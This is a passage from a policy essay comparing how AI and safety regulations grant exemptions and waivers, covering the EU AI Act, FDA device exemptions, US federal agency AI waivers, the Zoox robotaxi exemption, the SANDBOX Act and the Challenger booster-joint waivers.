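AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026) reports that the consumer group BEUC criticised the changes for weakening protection, while the industry groups CCIA and DIGITALEUROPE complained that the changes did not simplify the rules enough. The same disagreement underlies Article 6(3). Without an exemption, a college that used software to correct spelling in its admissions letters might need a full high-risk assessment for it, and the money spent would protect nobody. But providers judge for themselves whether their products qualify, and they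 can easily underestimate how much a product influences a decision. For example, a summary that leaves out an applicant's best job can determine who is hired, even if the manager believes she made the choice herself.

EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reports that the Commission plans to adopt final guidelines by the end of 2026. It describes the draft as not binding but likely to influence how authorities interpret Article 6.

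#### Research and defence

The Act does not apply to AI developed and used only for scientific research, or to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It also excludes research and testing before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. These exclusions depend on purpose, so they end when the purpose changes. If a police force starts using a system built for an army, the ordinary rules apply to that use.

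### Medical devices and the limits of the 510(k) exemption

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has exempted types of medical device from review for decades, and its rules are more explicit about what happens when a device changes. Before selling a moderate-risk device, a manufacturer usually has to send the agency a premarket notification, called a 510(k), showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The FDA exempts most low-risk types of device and some moderate-risk types from this requirement. Manufacturers of exempt devices must still generally register with the agency, list their products, report serious injuries and follow quality rules.

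A clause headed "Limitations of exemptions" appears in each part of the regulations that classifies devices. For radiology it is section 892.9. The exemption covers a device only as far as it has the "existing or reasonably foreseeable characteristics" of devices of its type that are already on the market. A manufacturer must submit a 510(k) after all in either of these cases:

- The device has a different intended use. The regulation's examples are a different medical purpose and use by ordinary people of something that only health professionals used before.
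- The device works by a different fundamental scientific technology. In the regulation's example, a surgical instrument cuts with a laser instead of a metal blade.

There are further limits for laboratory tests, where a wrong result could lead to a dangerous misdiagnosis.

The limits apply automatically, so the manufacturer has to recognise when its device is no longer exempt. If it starts selling an exempt device for home use, the exemption no longer covers the device, and selling it without a 510(k) is illegal even if the FDA has not noticed.

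In February 2025 the FDA sent a warning letter to Exer Labs, which sold AI software for analysing people's movements. The company had treated the product as exempt equipment for measuring exercise. The FDA objected that the company had gone beyond the exempt use by marketing the software to help screen for, diagnose and treat disorders of the muscles and nervous system. The agency could rely on the company's own claims about its product and did not have to prove that the software had harmed anyone or worked badly.

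#### How well the limits fit AI

The limit on intended use carries over to AI fairly well. Software that looks for broken wrists on X-rays has a new medical purpose when its maker offers it for finding bone tumours, and the change will usually be clear from the sales material.

The limit on technology fits AI less well. A manufacturer could replace the whole model inside its product, using a new design and new training data, and argue that both versions analyse images with machine learning. That argument might well succeed, judging by the regulation's example of a change in technology, which is a laser replacing a blade. Yet the new model could miss fractures that the old one found, or do worse on images from a particular brand of scanner, and neither limit covers accuracy. The FDA's quality rules require manufacturers to validate design changes, so the company should catch such a problem,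 but nobody outside it would check the result before hospitals used the new version.

#### The petition to exempt radiology software

Anyone may ask the FDA to exempt a type of moderate-risk device. At the end of 2025 the agency published a petition from Harrison.ai, an Australian company that makes AI for reading medical scans, and invited comments. It covers several types of software that help radiologists detect or diagnose disease, or that move urgent scans to the front of the queue. Under the proposed partial exemption, once a company had a 510(k) clearance for one product of the relevant type, it could launch others without a new 510(k), provided it monitored how they performed in use.

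The law gives the agency 120 days from such a notice to publish a final decision, so the deadline would have fallen in spring 2026. It is unclear whether the FDA has ruled. The law treats a petition as granted if the agency fails to respond within 180 days of receiving it, so delay can favour the applicant.

The case for the exemption is that reviewers now know this kind of software well. The FDA has authorised more than a thousand devices that use AI, most of them for radiology. A company that has taken one product through review knows what evidence the agency expects. Repeating the process for each new finding on the same chest X-ray delays tools that could help patients. Monitoring in hospitals may also reveal more than a premarket study of a few hundred stored images.

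The proposal's weakness is that it moves trust from a product to its manufacturer. Clearing software that detects collapsed lungs shows that this software was good enough, and perhaps that the company is competent. It is poor evidence that the company's next product can detect early lung cancer, a harder task with different errors. The monitoring condition helps only if someone compares the software's answers with the patients' eventual diagnoses, which may take years to emerge.

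An earlier attempt failed over a similar problem. In January 2021 the Department of Health and Human Services, to which the FDA belongs, proposed exempting 83 types of moderate-risk device from review, including several kinds of AI software for radiology. It relied heavily on the low number of reported injuries and malfunctions. The department and the FDA withdrew the proposal that April and concluded that such reports were not an adequate basis for exempting devices. The number of reports is especially uninformative for diagnostic software. If the program and the radiologist both miss a tumour, the patient may learn of the cancer a year later, and probably nobody will report the program.

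### How a wrong claim comes to light

The three rules give outsiders very different chances of discovering that a system does not belong to the exempt class.

| Exemption | Who decides whether a system belongs | What puts a system outside it | How others could find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models in the US framework | The developer, by planning to publish the weights | Keeping the weights private, if the model is also capable and risky enough | Seeing that nobody can download the model, then testing it |
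| Article 6(3) | The provider, in a written assessment | Profiling, or material influence on decisions | Checking the EU database and requesting the assessment |
| 510(k) exemption | The manufacturer | A new intended use or a different fundamental technology | Inspecting the company, reading its advertising, investigating reported injuries |

Only the European rule makes the provider explain its reasoning when it claims the exemption. An official who later doubts the claim can compare the system with the explanation, and a provider that has to sign an explanation may think harder about whether it is true. But the explanation goes out of date if the provider doesn't revise it after updating the system.

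The FDA's limits are clearer about change, but the agency has to look for breaches itself. Its inspectors can enter a factory or office and read the design files. This power matters most when a company changes its technology, because advertising may not reveal the change. An authority that relied on public documents alone would miss a company that replaced its model without announcing it, though it would catch one that promoted a new use.

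Under the American testing framework, it is easy to establish whether a model is open but hard to decide whether a closed model should have gone through review, because that depends on a classified threshold and undefined terms. A rival, journalist or customer who suspected that a company had wrongly stayed out could not prove it. The government could test the model after release and find that it exceeded the threshold, so the exemption had not applied. But the company would have broken no rule, because participation is voluntary, and attackers would have had access to the model since its release.

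## Waivers that governments grant case by case

For a case-by-case waiver, someone has to make a request and a government official has to decide on it. The decision usually leaves a document with a name, a date and a reason, which a class exemption seldom does. But waivers take effort, and an organisation may have easier ways to avoid the same requirement. Since April 2026, US federal agencies have had to follow minimum safety practices for their own most consequential AI. They have reclassified several systems and moved others back to trials, but only one waiver appears in press coverage of their records.

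### How a federal agency waives a safety practice

M-25-21, a memorandum from the Executive Office of the President, sets seven minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. Agencies must test the system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it in use, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer people a way to appeal, and collect feedback. They had until 3 April 2026 to do this or safely stop using the system.

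Suppose a disaster agency has software that estimates from aerial photographs how badly each house is damaged, and uses the results to decide which families get emergency money first. A hurricane strikes a region where the agency has never tried the software, and testing it on local houses would take three weeks. The agency's chief AI officer may waive the test if testing would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or if it would be "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

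The first ground applies in this hypothetical case if, without a waiver, families would spend three more weeks in unsafe houses. The second is looser, because the agency itself judges which operations are critical and which delays are unacceptable. Lack of access to a supplier's model is a weak reason for a waiver on either ground, because M-25-21 tells agencies without access to query the system and study its outputs, or to have the supplier run it on the agency's test data.

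The officer must record the decision in writing and base it on a risk assessment of the specific system in its specific setting. A general finding that damage-assessment software is low-risk would not be enough. The officer consults other officials but cannot delegate the decision to a subordinate.

A waiver covers one or more requirements for a specific application or component, so the officer could waive testing for the part that estimates damage and still require it for the part that matches houses to applicants. M-25-21 allows waivers of requirements "in this section", which taken literally could include the duty to report waivers. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), avoids this problem by referring only to the minimum practices.

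The officer then has 30 days to report the scope, justification and evidence to OMB, but the waiver does not need OMB's approval. The agency records the waiver centrally and publishes a summary with the justification. If the agency leaves the system off its public list, it must still publish how many such uses have waivers and how many practices it has waived for each. An agency with no waivers must say so publicly.

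If the disaster agency later used the same estimates to look for fraudulent claims, the officer would have to reassess the waiver because the context would have changed significantly. Otherwise, the officer certifies each year that the waiver is still valid. The officer can revoke it at any time and must also report the revocation to OMB within 30 days.

These steps leave a good audit trail, but they set no maximum duration and require no compensating measures. The agency that wants to use the system also decides whether to excuse it, and the same officer reviews that decision every year. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) goes further with a template for hiring software, which has spaces for the waiver's scope, its duration and the "compensating controls" that remain. Kupor directs the government's personnel office, but agencies may adapt or ignore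 the template.

An agency can run a pilot without a waiver if the chief AI officer certifies it, the agency tracks the certificate centrally, and the pilot follows the minimum practices "where practicable". M-25-21 limits a pilot's scale and duration but gives no figures. It requires the agency to send OMB a justification and publish one for a waiver, but not for a pilot. The disaster agency could call its first month a pilot, though that would be hard to defend if the software were ranking every damaged house in the region.

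### What changed from M-24-10

M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, a memorandum from the Biden administration. The waiver clause barely changed. Young (2024), in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, had already set the same two grounds, the same ban on delegation and the same 30-day deadline for reporting. The larger changes were to the alternatives:

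- Finding that a system is not covered: both memoranda presume that AI for certain purposes, such as hiring, needs the safeguards. Under M-24-10 only the chief AI officer could decide otherwise, after a documented risk assessment, and had to report the decision to OMB within 30 days. Now an "appropriate agency official" can decide and notify the officer in writing, and OMB sees the decision if it asks.
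- Pilots: M-24-10 encouraged them as a last stage of testing but gave them no general exemption. It excused AI that an agency was only evaluating for purchase or testing to meet the practices.
- Extensions: an agency could ask OMB for up to one more year if it explained how it would limit the risks and eventually comply. OMB would not renew the extension. M-25-21 has no such arrangement, so agencies lost the only option with an outside decision-maker and a fixed end.

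M-25-21 also dropped some practices, including the duty to test certain systems for unlawful discrimination, so there is less to waive.

As a result, the narrowest form of relief now takes the most work. To skip only the independent review, an agency needs a risk assessment, a decision by its chief AI officer, a report to OMB and yearly certification. If an official instead finds that the system is not high-impact, none of the seven practices applies, and the agency needs only a written note. The finding has to be correct, but nobody outside the agency routinely checks it.

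Under Kupor's hiring memo, such findings can cover even software that ranks applicants. The memo advises that this software is typically not high-impact if an official independently reviews the applications and can justify the result from them. If officials merely approve the ranking, the agency must treat the software as high-impact. The distinction is sensible, but it depends on how carefully busy staff read each application. The memo also tells agencies to keep waivers and findings in separate documents, because an agency that asks for a waiver accepts that the practice applies.

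Agencies have also differed in how they plan to use waivers. The General Services Administration had no distinct criteria for granting them under M-24-10, according to its *Artificial intelligence compliance plan* (2025). The National Archives intends to grant them only in "exceptional circumstances", the National Law Review reports.

### What agencies have published since April 2026

For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done by the deadline. Most of the published lists did not mention waivers. In the one waiver the article describes, the Energy Department waived the independent review for a Los Alamos National Laboratory tool that finds lessons learned in old documents.

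In the entry's only sentence on the subject, the department states that its chief AI officer waived the practice and reported this to OMB. It does not give the ground for the waiver or the date it began. The department also lists the tool as not high-impact, in which case it needed no waiver. Officials may have first treated the tool as high-impact and later changed their minds, or someone may have filled in the form out of caution.

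There may be other waivers, because no government-wide count is public. Although few waivers are known, some agencies had not adopted all the required practices. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact system had the proper safeguards, but its own list showed that monitoring was still in development and no independent review had been completed. The Environmental Protection Agency's one deployed high-impact system had not met all the requirements either. An agency in that position should have stopped using the system unless it had a waiver.

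Other agencies changed how they described their systems:

- The Energy Department reclassified two uses of Microsoft's Copilot at Oak Ridge National Laboratory as not high-impact.
- The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system.
- Veterans Affairs moved four high-impact uses back from deployment to development or retired them. It also filled in the safeguard entries for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which included help with reading breast exams.

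Some of these changes were probably right. An office assistant that drafts emails is rarely a principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights, and M-25-21 requires agencies to retire systems that lack safeguards. But without knowing the reasons, an outsider can't tell whether a change corrected a mistake or was made for convenience.

The Department of Homeland Security, which has more than 50 high-impact uses, published its updated AI inventory in July, three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that Customs and Border Protection had downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and had erased its safeguard information. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had relabelled a licence-plate tool as a pilot, although the department's records show it in operation since September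 2025. ICE had also deleted that tool's safeguard entries.

Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that the determination that most needed explaining was the least explained. The department did explain one downgrade, describing the visa database involved as an advanced search function. It also raised a Transportation Security Administration tool to high-impact.

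OMB's form explains some of the missing information. It requires the safeguard entries only for fully deployed, high-impact systems, so an agency that changes either label no longer has to fill them in. OMB also asks for less about findings than it once did. *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) covered determinations, extensions and waivers, while the 2025 instructions set a publication date only for waivers. M-25-21 still requires agencies to publish a summary of each finding and its justification, but the form does little to remind them.

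An agency can also omit a practice by relying on how the practice is worded. M-25-21 requires appeals "when appropriate", and the department marked appeals as not applicable for the Transportation Security Administration tool. Bowman objected that the tool could contribute to someone being detained or prevented from travelling. If so, an appeal is plainly appropriate, and the agency had to either provide one or waive the requirement and explain why.

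Another gap, in Homeland Security's public record, is harder to excuse. FedScoop had reported in January that ICE was using Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people from photographs, before finishing the impact assessment. The required safeguards were not yet due then. But between April and July, the public had no updated record from the department of whether such tools had those safeguards or waivers. If the department had no waivers, it could have closed part of that gap with the one-line statement that M-25-21 already requires.

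### A robotaxi without a steering wheel

In the United States, a separate regulator grants waivers from vehicle safety rules and limits how many vehicles they cover. Manufacturers must meet federal safety standards that assume a human driver and so require features such as mirrors and a windscreen. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can exempt a vehicle from some of these standards under Part 555 of its regulations. The law calls this a temporary exemption, but it works as a waiver because it covers one company's vehicle.

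On 30 July 2026, NHTSA granted a Part 555 exemption to Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary that builds robotaxis without steering wheels or pedals. It was the first for a commercial robotaxi, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The agency granted it on the ground of overall safety, concluding that the vehicle would be as safe as one that met federal safety standards. Part 555 also allows exemptions for economic hardship, new safety features and low-emission vehicles.

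The public could follow the application. In September 2025, NHTSA (2025) announced that it had received the request and had not reached a conclusion. The following March, it asked for comments on the merits and on what conditions to impose. The docket page for *Zoox, Inc.– Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (Federal Register, 2026) shows 120 comments. The decision came about ten months after the first notice, which is slow for a technology company but gave critics a chance to object before the vehicles went into paid service.

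#### What the exemption covers

NHTSA's *Notice of grant of application for temporary exemption* excuses the Zoox sedan from portions of eight standards. The standards' titles alone can make the exemption look broader than it is. One of the eight is the standard on protecting occupants in a crash, but the waived part concerns where the airbag warning labels go, according to Motor1's *Zoox Can Start Charging For Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis In Las Vegas* (2026).

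None of the waived provisions concerns how well the software drives. No federal standard for driving performance exists yet, although NHTSA has started work on one. Federal clearance of Zoox therefore does not mean that its software passed a federal driving test.

The exemption also leaves state law in place. Levin reports in *In A First, U.S. Clears Zoox's Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis For Paid Rides* that Zoox still needed permits from two California agencies before it could charge for rides there. The exemption does not prevent recalls either. Transport Topics notes in *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis* that Zoox had recently recalled software because of how its cars handle heavy smoke.

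#### What the cap does

Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028. Press reports disagreed about this limit. *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (Funk, 2026) gave it as 2,500 vehicles over two years, while Transport Topics gave it as 5,000. The higher figure fits the law, which sets its limit for any 12-month period.

Funk reports that Amazon hopes eventually to build up to 10,000 robotaxis a year, four times what the exemption allows. To reach that scale, Zoox needs either a change in the rules or a vehicle that complies with them. In the meantime, it has a strong commercial reason to show NHTSA good results.

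The cap also limits how much harm a hidden fault can do, but it restricts what regulators can learn. If 2,500 vehicles each drove 50,000 miles in a year, they would cover 125 million miles. American roads average roughly one death per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would cause an average of 1.25 deaths over the same distance, with about a 29% chance of causing none. A year without a death would therefore be weak evidence that Zoox is safer than human drivers. Regulators could learn much more from a fleet this size about minor crashes and near misses, which happen far more often.

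The cap limits the possible damage, but without the reporting conditions NHTSA would learn little from the exemption. According to Motor1, Zoox must report crashes, safety-related incidents and the driving system's behaviour in real traffic, among other things. NHTSA can use these reports when it decides whether to keep or extend the exemption.

#### Permission that grows during the exemption

NHTSA also uses "operational authorizations" to control where and how the vehicles run. According to Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, a manufacturer starts under an initial authorization and can later request changes, which lets the agency expand the operation in steps as the technology matures. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) calls this a meaningful departure from fixed standards that apply to every vehicle.

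The exemption conditions therefore cover the driving software, even though the waived standards do not. A company that installs its software in an ordinary car needs no exemption, so it does not have to accept these conditions. Waymo, the market leader, uses modified cars with conventional controls. Zoox faces more federal supervision because its cars lack wipers and mirrors, which have little to do with how well its software detects cyclists.

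Stepwise permission suits a product that changes every few weeks. But the July 2026 notice will not establish what Zoox may do in 2027, because an authorisation may have changed by then. Anyone checking a particular trip will need the authorisation that was in force that day.

### Emergency waivers in the EU and the Pentagon

Article 46 of the EU's AI Act lets a national authority allow a high-risk system onto the market before its conformity assessment is complete. The authority must have exceptional reasons concerning public security, people's life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructure assets. The permission covers a specific system in one country for a limited period while the assessment continues. The Act does not fix the length of that period, but it requires the developer to finish the assessment without undue delay.

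Article 46 postpones the formal assessment but leaves the safety requirements in force. The authority may permit a system only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's substantive rules, such as those on data quality and human oversight. This condition is strict and may be awkward to apply in an emergency, because the authority must reach its conclusion without the completed assessment that would normally support it.

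In an urgent case, police and civil protection authorities may start using a system first and request permission during or after its use. If permission is refused, they must stop at once and discard all the results. This gives them a reason to consider the limits beforehand, although officers will still remember any results they have already acted on.

The authority informs the Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object. This duty does not cover sensitive police information, and Article 46 does not require the authority to publish the permission. The high-risk rules do not apply yet, so nobody has seen how authorities will use the article.

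US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in cases of "urgent military need", but cannot waive the legal review. The directive deals with testing separately, so the waiver removes the senior officials' check on the test results but not the duty to test.

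It sets no limit on how many weapons the armed forces may field under a waiver or for how long. Congress has required the department to report on systems that receive approval or a waiver, which allows some outside scrutiny, but the public may never learn of a particular case. Secrecy is easier to justify here than for a hiring tool, since an enemy could use published details to learn how a weapon works.

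Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy created a much broader power in January 2026 by establishing a board to remove barriers to adoption. The board can waive internal requirements that do not come from statute, and the strategy lists testing and certification as possible barriers. Because the board is meant to speed adoption, an official does not first have to show that following a rule would increase risk. Directive 3000.09 is itself a departmental policy, but it is unclear whether the board could waive it. If it could, the narrower waiver's condition of urgent need would offer little protection.

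### The proposed SANDBOX Act

The *SANDBOX Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill by Republican Ted Cruz, would let companies ask for relief from almost any federal regulation that hinders an AI product. It would create a "regulatory sandbox", a trial in which companies operate under relaxed rules while officials watch. The White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy would run the sandbox, and the agency responsible for each rule would decide whether to waive it.

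An applicant would have to name the rules it wanted waived, describe the foreseeable risks and explain why the benefits outweighed them. It could not start until it had signed an agreement on how it would limit those risks. It would have to report any incident that harmed a consumer within 72 hours, and tell customers that the product was a temporary demonstration. Customers would keep their existing right to sue. These conditions are more specific than those M-25-21 imposes on agencies.

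The deadlines favour approval. An agency would have 90 days to decide and could ask for 30 more. If it missed the deadline, the director of the science office could presume it had no objection. An agency with too few experts might therefore waive a rule because it didn't finish its review in time. The director could also overturn a refusal on appeal.

A waiver would last two years and could be renewed up to four times for two years each, for a total of ten years. The director would have to grant a renewal unless circumstances had materially changed or the company was breaking its agreement. A waiver would have no limit on the number of customers, so it could cover millions of people.

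The director could revoke a waiver early if the company broke its agreement and failed to correct this within 30 days, or longer if the director allowed. The revocation clause does not cover a company that keeps to its agreement but discovers an unforeseen danger. Unless the agreement provided for an earlier stop, the director might have to wait almost two years, until the next renewal, to take that danger into account.

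The director could also apply for a waiver without any company asking. Once an agency approved it, other companies could apply to use it under their own agreements. Such a waiver would be close to a class exemption, although each user would still have individual conditions.

The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* presents the SANDBOX Act as simplifying regulation while preserving accountability. R Street's *The Cruz AI Policy Framework & SANDBOX Act* supports sandboxes as a way to encourage policy change where existing rules hold back new products. The Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* objects that the bill would create an unprecedented mechanism for broad deregulation. The critics are right about its breadth, because a company could seek relief from an ordinary consumer protection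 rule, not just a rule written for AI, if its product used AI.

The bill has little chance of passing soon. LegisLetter's *S. 2750* showed no action after its referral to committee in September 2025, and the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. Cruz or another senator could reintroduce it, but Democrats won both chambers in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

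### Comparing the procedures

| Procedure | Grounds | What one waiver covers | Limits on time or number | Conditions | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | The practice would raise overall risk or block critical operations | One or more practices for one application or component | No maximum; yearly certification | New assessment after significant change | Summary and justification |
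| Article 46 | Exceptional reasons, such as public security or protecting life | Conformity assessment for one system in one country | Limited period during the assessment | System must meet the substantive rules | Notice to the Commission and member states |
| Part 555, as applied to Zoox | Equivalent overall safety | Parts of eight standards for one vehicle | 2,500 vehicles a year for two years | Incident reports and operational authorisations | Notices, public comments and a published decision |
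| SANDBOX Act (proposed) | Benefits outweigh risks | Named federal rules for one product or method | Two years, renewable up to ten; no customer limit | Written agreement and 72-hour incident notice | Notice to customers and reports to Congress |
| Directive 3000.09 | Urgent military need | Senior review of one weapon system | None stated | Legal review remains | Reports to Congress |
| Defense Department board | Removing barriers to AI adoption | Internal rules not required by statute | None stated | None stated | None stated |

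Under Part 555, an agency separate from the manufacturer applies a numerical cap and takes public comment before it decides. Under M-25-21, an agency can waive requirements for itself, and outsiders have a right to see the justification only afterward.

### When a temporary waiver becomes permanent

The best argument for waivers is that some rules fit new technology badly, and officials learn this sooner by trying an exception than by debating one. For example, a rule requiring windscreen wipers protects nobody in a car with no driver. Delay is harmful too. Levin recalls that Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, sought an exemption for a similar vehicle and had not received it when the company closed.

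Zoox's case shows how a series of temporary permissions can lead to a permanent change. NHTSA first allowed the company to give free demonstration rides in August 2025. Earlier trials were small. From 2016 through 2024, NHTSA exempted 347 imported automated vehicles for 295 projects, an average of just over one vehicle per project. By July 2026, more than half a million people had ridden in Zoox's vehicles, and the company could begin charging for rides. NHTSA is now rewriting several of the standards it waived and says individual exemptions may no longer be necessary once it has done so.

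This is a good outcome for wipers and sun visors, and the public can comment on the change. But the first company to get a waiver could also shape later standards. NHTSA has said its oversight can evolve with Zoox's technology, and Reason's *The Trump Administration Just Named a Front-Runner in the Robotaxi Race* (2026) warns that standards modelled on one company's design could keep its competitors out.

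Renewal without a fresh decision is more troubling. Under the SANDBOX Act, a company would normally get its renewal unless the director found a reason to refuse. Under M-25-21, an officer can certify the same waiver every year without new tests, and the officer who first granted it may be reluctant to call it a mistake. Old waivers can accumulate this way. The extension in M-24-10 avoided this problem because it ended after a year and could not be renewed, but a fixed end date can force an agency to abandon a useful system that is nearly compliant.

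A reasonable compromise is to let a waiver continue only if its holder supplies evidence that was not available when the waiver was granted. That evidence could be Zoox's incident reports, or the results of a test that the disaster agency skipped during the emergency and ran afterward, when the reason for skipping it no longer applied.

One provision of Part 555 works against this. If a company applies for renewal at least 60 days before its exemption expires, the exemption continues until NHTSA decides, however long that takes. By the summer of 2028 Zoox could have 5,000 vehicles on the road, with staff and customers who depend on them. Hunton also reports an interim rule that makes vehicles eligible even if the company built them before getting an exemption, so a manufacturer may already have many finished robotaxis when it applies. A refusal would then cost the company far more than in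 2026, and officials would need strong evidence of danger to refuse.

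## What three accident inquiries found about old approvals and waivers

Official inquiries into the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia and of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners show what happens when an organisation relies on an old waiver for years. The AI waivers described so far are too recent to show this. The accident investigators had access to internal records and to people who had worked on the programmes.

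### The waiver for Challenger's booster joint

Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in the right-hand booster rocket. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between a booster's segments, so that the second could hold if the first leaked.

A 1977 NASA rule required most shuttle systems to be "fail-safe", meaning able to suffer one failure and still end the mission safely. In a test that year, the booster joint opened under pressure, although its designers had expected it to close, and this could leave the second O-ring loose. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), known as the Rogers Commission, found that managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center did not accept that this could happen until further tests in 1982. On 17 December 1982, they reclassified the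 joint as one that had no dependable backup and whose failure would destroy the shuttle and kill the crew.

The joint no longer met the fail-safe rule, so NASA needed a waiver to keep flying. Michael Weeks, a senior official at headquarters, approved one on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. Two other managers told the Rogers Commission that NASA had approved the waiver so that this launch could go ahead. Weeks denied this. He cited a 1980 review and said that people in the programme had considered the boosters one of their smallest worries.

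Glynn Lunney, who managed the shuttle programme at the time, had assumed that the second ring would fail only in the rare case that small variations in the parts added up in the worst possible way. The waiver did not mention this assumption and allowed NASA to fly even with no dependable backup.

Ring damage then became more common, for reasons that had little to do with the joint's design. Technicians checked the seals before each flight by pumping air between the two rings. They raised the pressure of this leak test to make it more reliable, but the extra pressure could blow holes in the putty that protected the rings from heat. During the first nine flights, NASA found ring damage in only one joint between segments. From the tenth flight, when the test pressure rose to 200 pounds per square inch, more than half the flights had damage in these joints. In the nozzle joint, the share of flights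 with damage rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88% as technicians raised the pressure in two steps.

NASA kept flying under the 1983 waiver and treated O-ring erosion as tolerable within limits. Engineers calculated that hot gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in a laboratory test, which left a margin of about 5%.

In January 1985 a shuttle took off with its joints at 53°F (12°C), the coldest launch so far, and hot gas got past several rings. Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, warned that low temperatures made this more likely. Its analysis filled 18 pages at an intermediate review but only one at the headquarters review on 21 February. That page did not mention temperature, and it gave as one reason for accepting the risk the "redundancy" of a backup that NASA had declared undependable two years earlier.

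### A launch constraint waived six times

After a flight in April 1985, engineers found that the first ring in a nozzle joint had never sealed. It had eroded by 0.171 inches, when they had predicted at most 0.070, and the second ring had eroded by 0.032 inches instead of 0.004. In July Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, which was supposed to block further launches until NASA had solved the problem or had good reason to think it would not recur. He then waived it for each of the next six flights.

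Mulloy told the Rogers Commission that a constraint meant checking before each flight that the latest data was still within past experience. But that experience now included a ring that had failed completely. The constraint also covered only the nozzle joint, not the joints between segments, one of which failed on Challenger. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to Mulloy that if the erosion analysis had been wrong for one kind of joint, he should have doubted it for the other.

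NASA's procedures required Marshall to report constraints to the programme managers above it. According to the Rogers Commission, neither Jesse Moore, who chaired the final readiness review, nor Arnold Aldrich, the programme manager, knew about the constraint or any of its six waivers. Mulloy testified that everyone knew about the O-ring concerns and that the review records would show it, but the records for Challenger's last flight contained nothing about them. Thiokol officials also said they had not known about the constraint, although company letters cited the report that contained it.

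By the time Challenger launched on 28 January 1986, the constraint had disappeared from the paperwork, and no waiver was on record. In December 1985 Thiokol had asked Marshall to close its open O-ring problems while engineers were still working on a repair. Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who drafted the request, told the Rogers Commission he did so "because I was asked to do it." On 23 January staff at Marshall marked the problem as closed. Mulloy called this a mistake and said the constraint had still applied and been waived. But because of the entry, nobody raised the constraint at the readiness review.

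On the morning of the Challenger launch, the joint temperature was 31°F, just below freezing. In a Thiokol test the previous year, an O-ring at 50°F had still not regained contact with the metal after ten minutes. NASA had based its 1983 waiver on an analysis of the second ring that covered the shape of the parts but not the effect of cold on rubber, so the analysis did not apply to that morning's conditions.

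Correct information about the waiver was also hard to find. The Rogers Commission found that most problem reports still described the joint as having a backup, as did Marshall's tracking system more than five weeks after the accident. A manager who checked those reports instead of the waiver would have concluded that the joint needed no waiver.

### The normalization of deviance

In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known explanation of how NASA came to accept the damage. In her account, engineers notice that a part is not behaving as its designers predicted, study the problem, and decide that it is tolerable. The next time, they compare the damage with what they accepted before rather than with the original design, so the range of acceptable damage grows. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

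This can happen without anyone breaking a rule. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes Vaughan as saying that she set out to study the most controversial rule violations at NASA and discovered that the actions had complied with the agency's rules. NASA's use of waivers was one example.

The designers of the space shuttle's booster joints expected no erosion of the O-rings. By 1984 NASA was accepting erosion up to a calculated limit, and it kept flying after a ring exceeded that limit in 1985. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Rogers Commission, compared this to Russian roulette, because each safe return seemed to justify the next launch. But the 24 flights before Challenger's last one were weak evidence of safety. Even if every launch had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would have been 38%.

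A serious criticism of Vaughan's explanation is that it overstates how widely the damage was accepted. A Marshall memo from 1979 called Thiokol's defence of the design "completely unacceptable". In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his managers that a failure could kill the crew. Robert Ebeling, a manager there, thought the company should stop shipping motors until it had fixed the joint. These people still saw the damage as abnormal, but they did not have the power to stop the flights. On this view, a theory about culture distracts from the managers who had that power and chose to continue. Failing to report the launch constraint also broke a written rule.

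Both views have support in the testimony. Boisjoly said test results on the second ring had made him comfortable with continuing to fly under normal conditions, so even one of the strongest critics had accepted some of the risk. The reporting rules were also scattered across many documents, and people at NASA disagreed about which ones applied. Vaughan's account seems most convincing for the years before 1985, but it explains less about the attempt to close a problem that everyone involved knew was unsolved. An auditor who looked only for broken rules would have missed most of the earlier drift, but a search for drift alone might not have led the auditor to ask who wanted the problem closed.

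### Columbia's backlog of waivers

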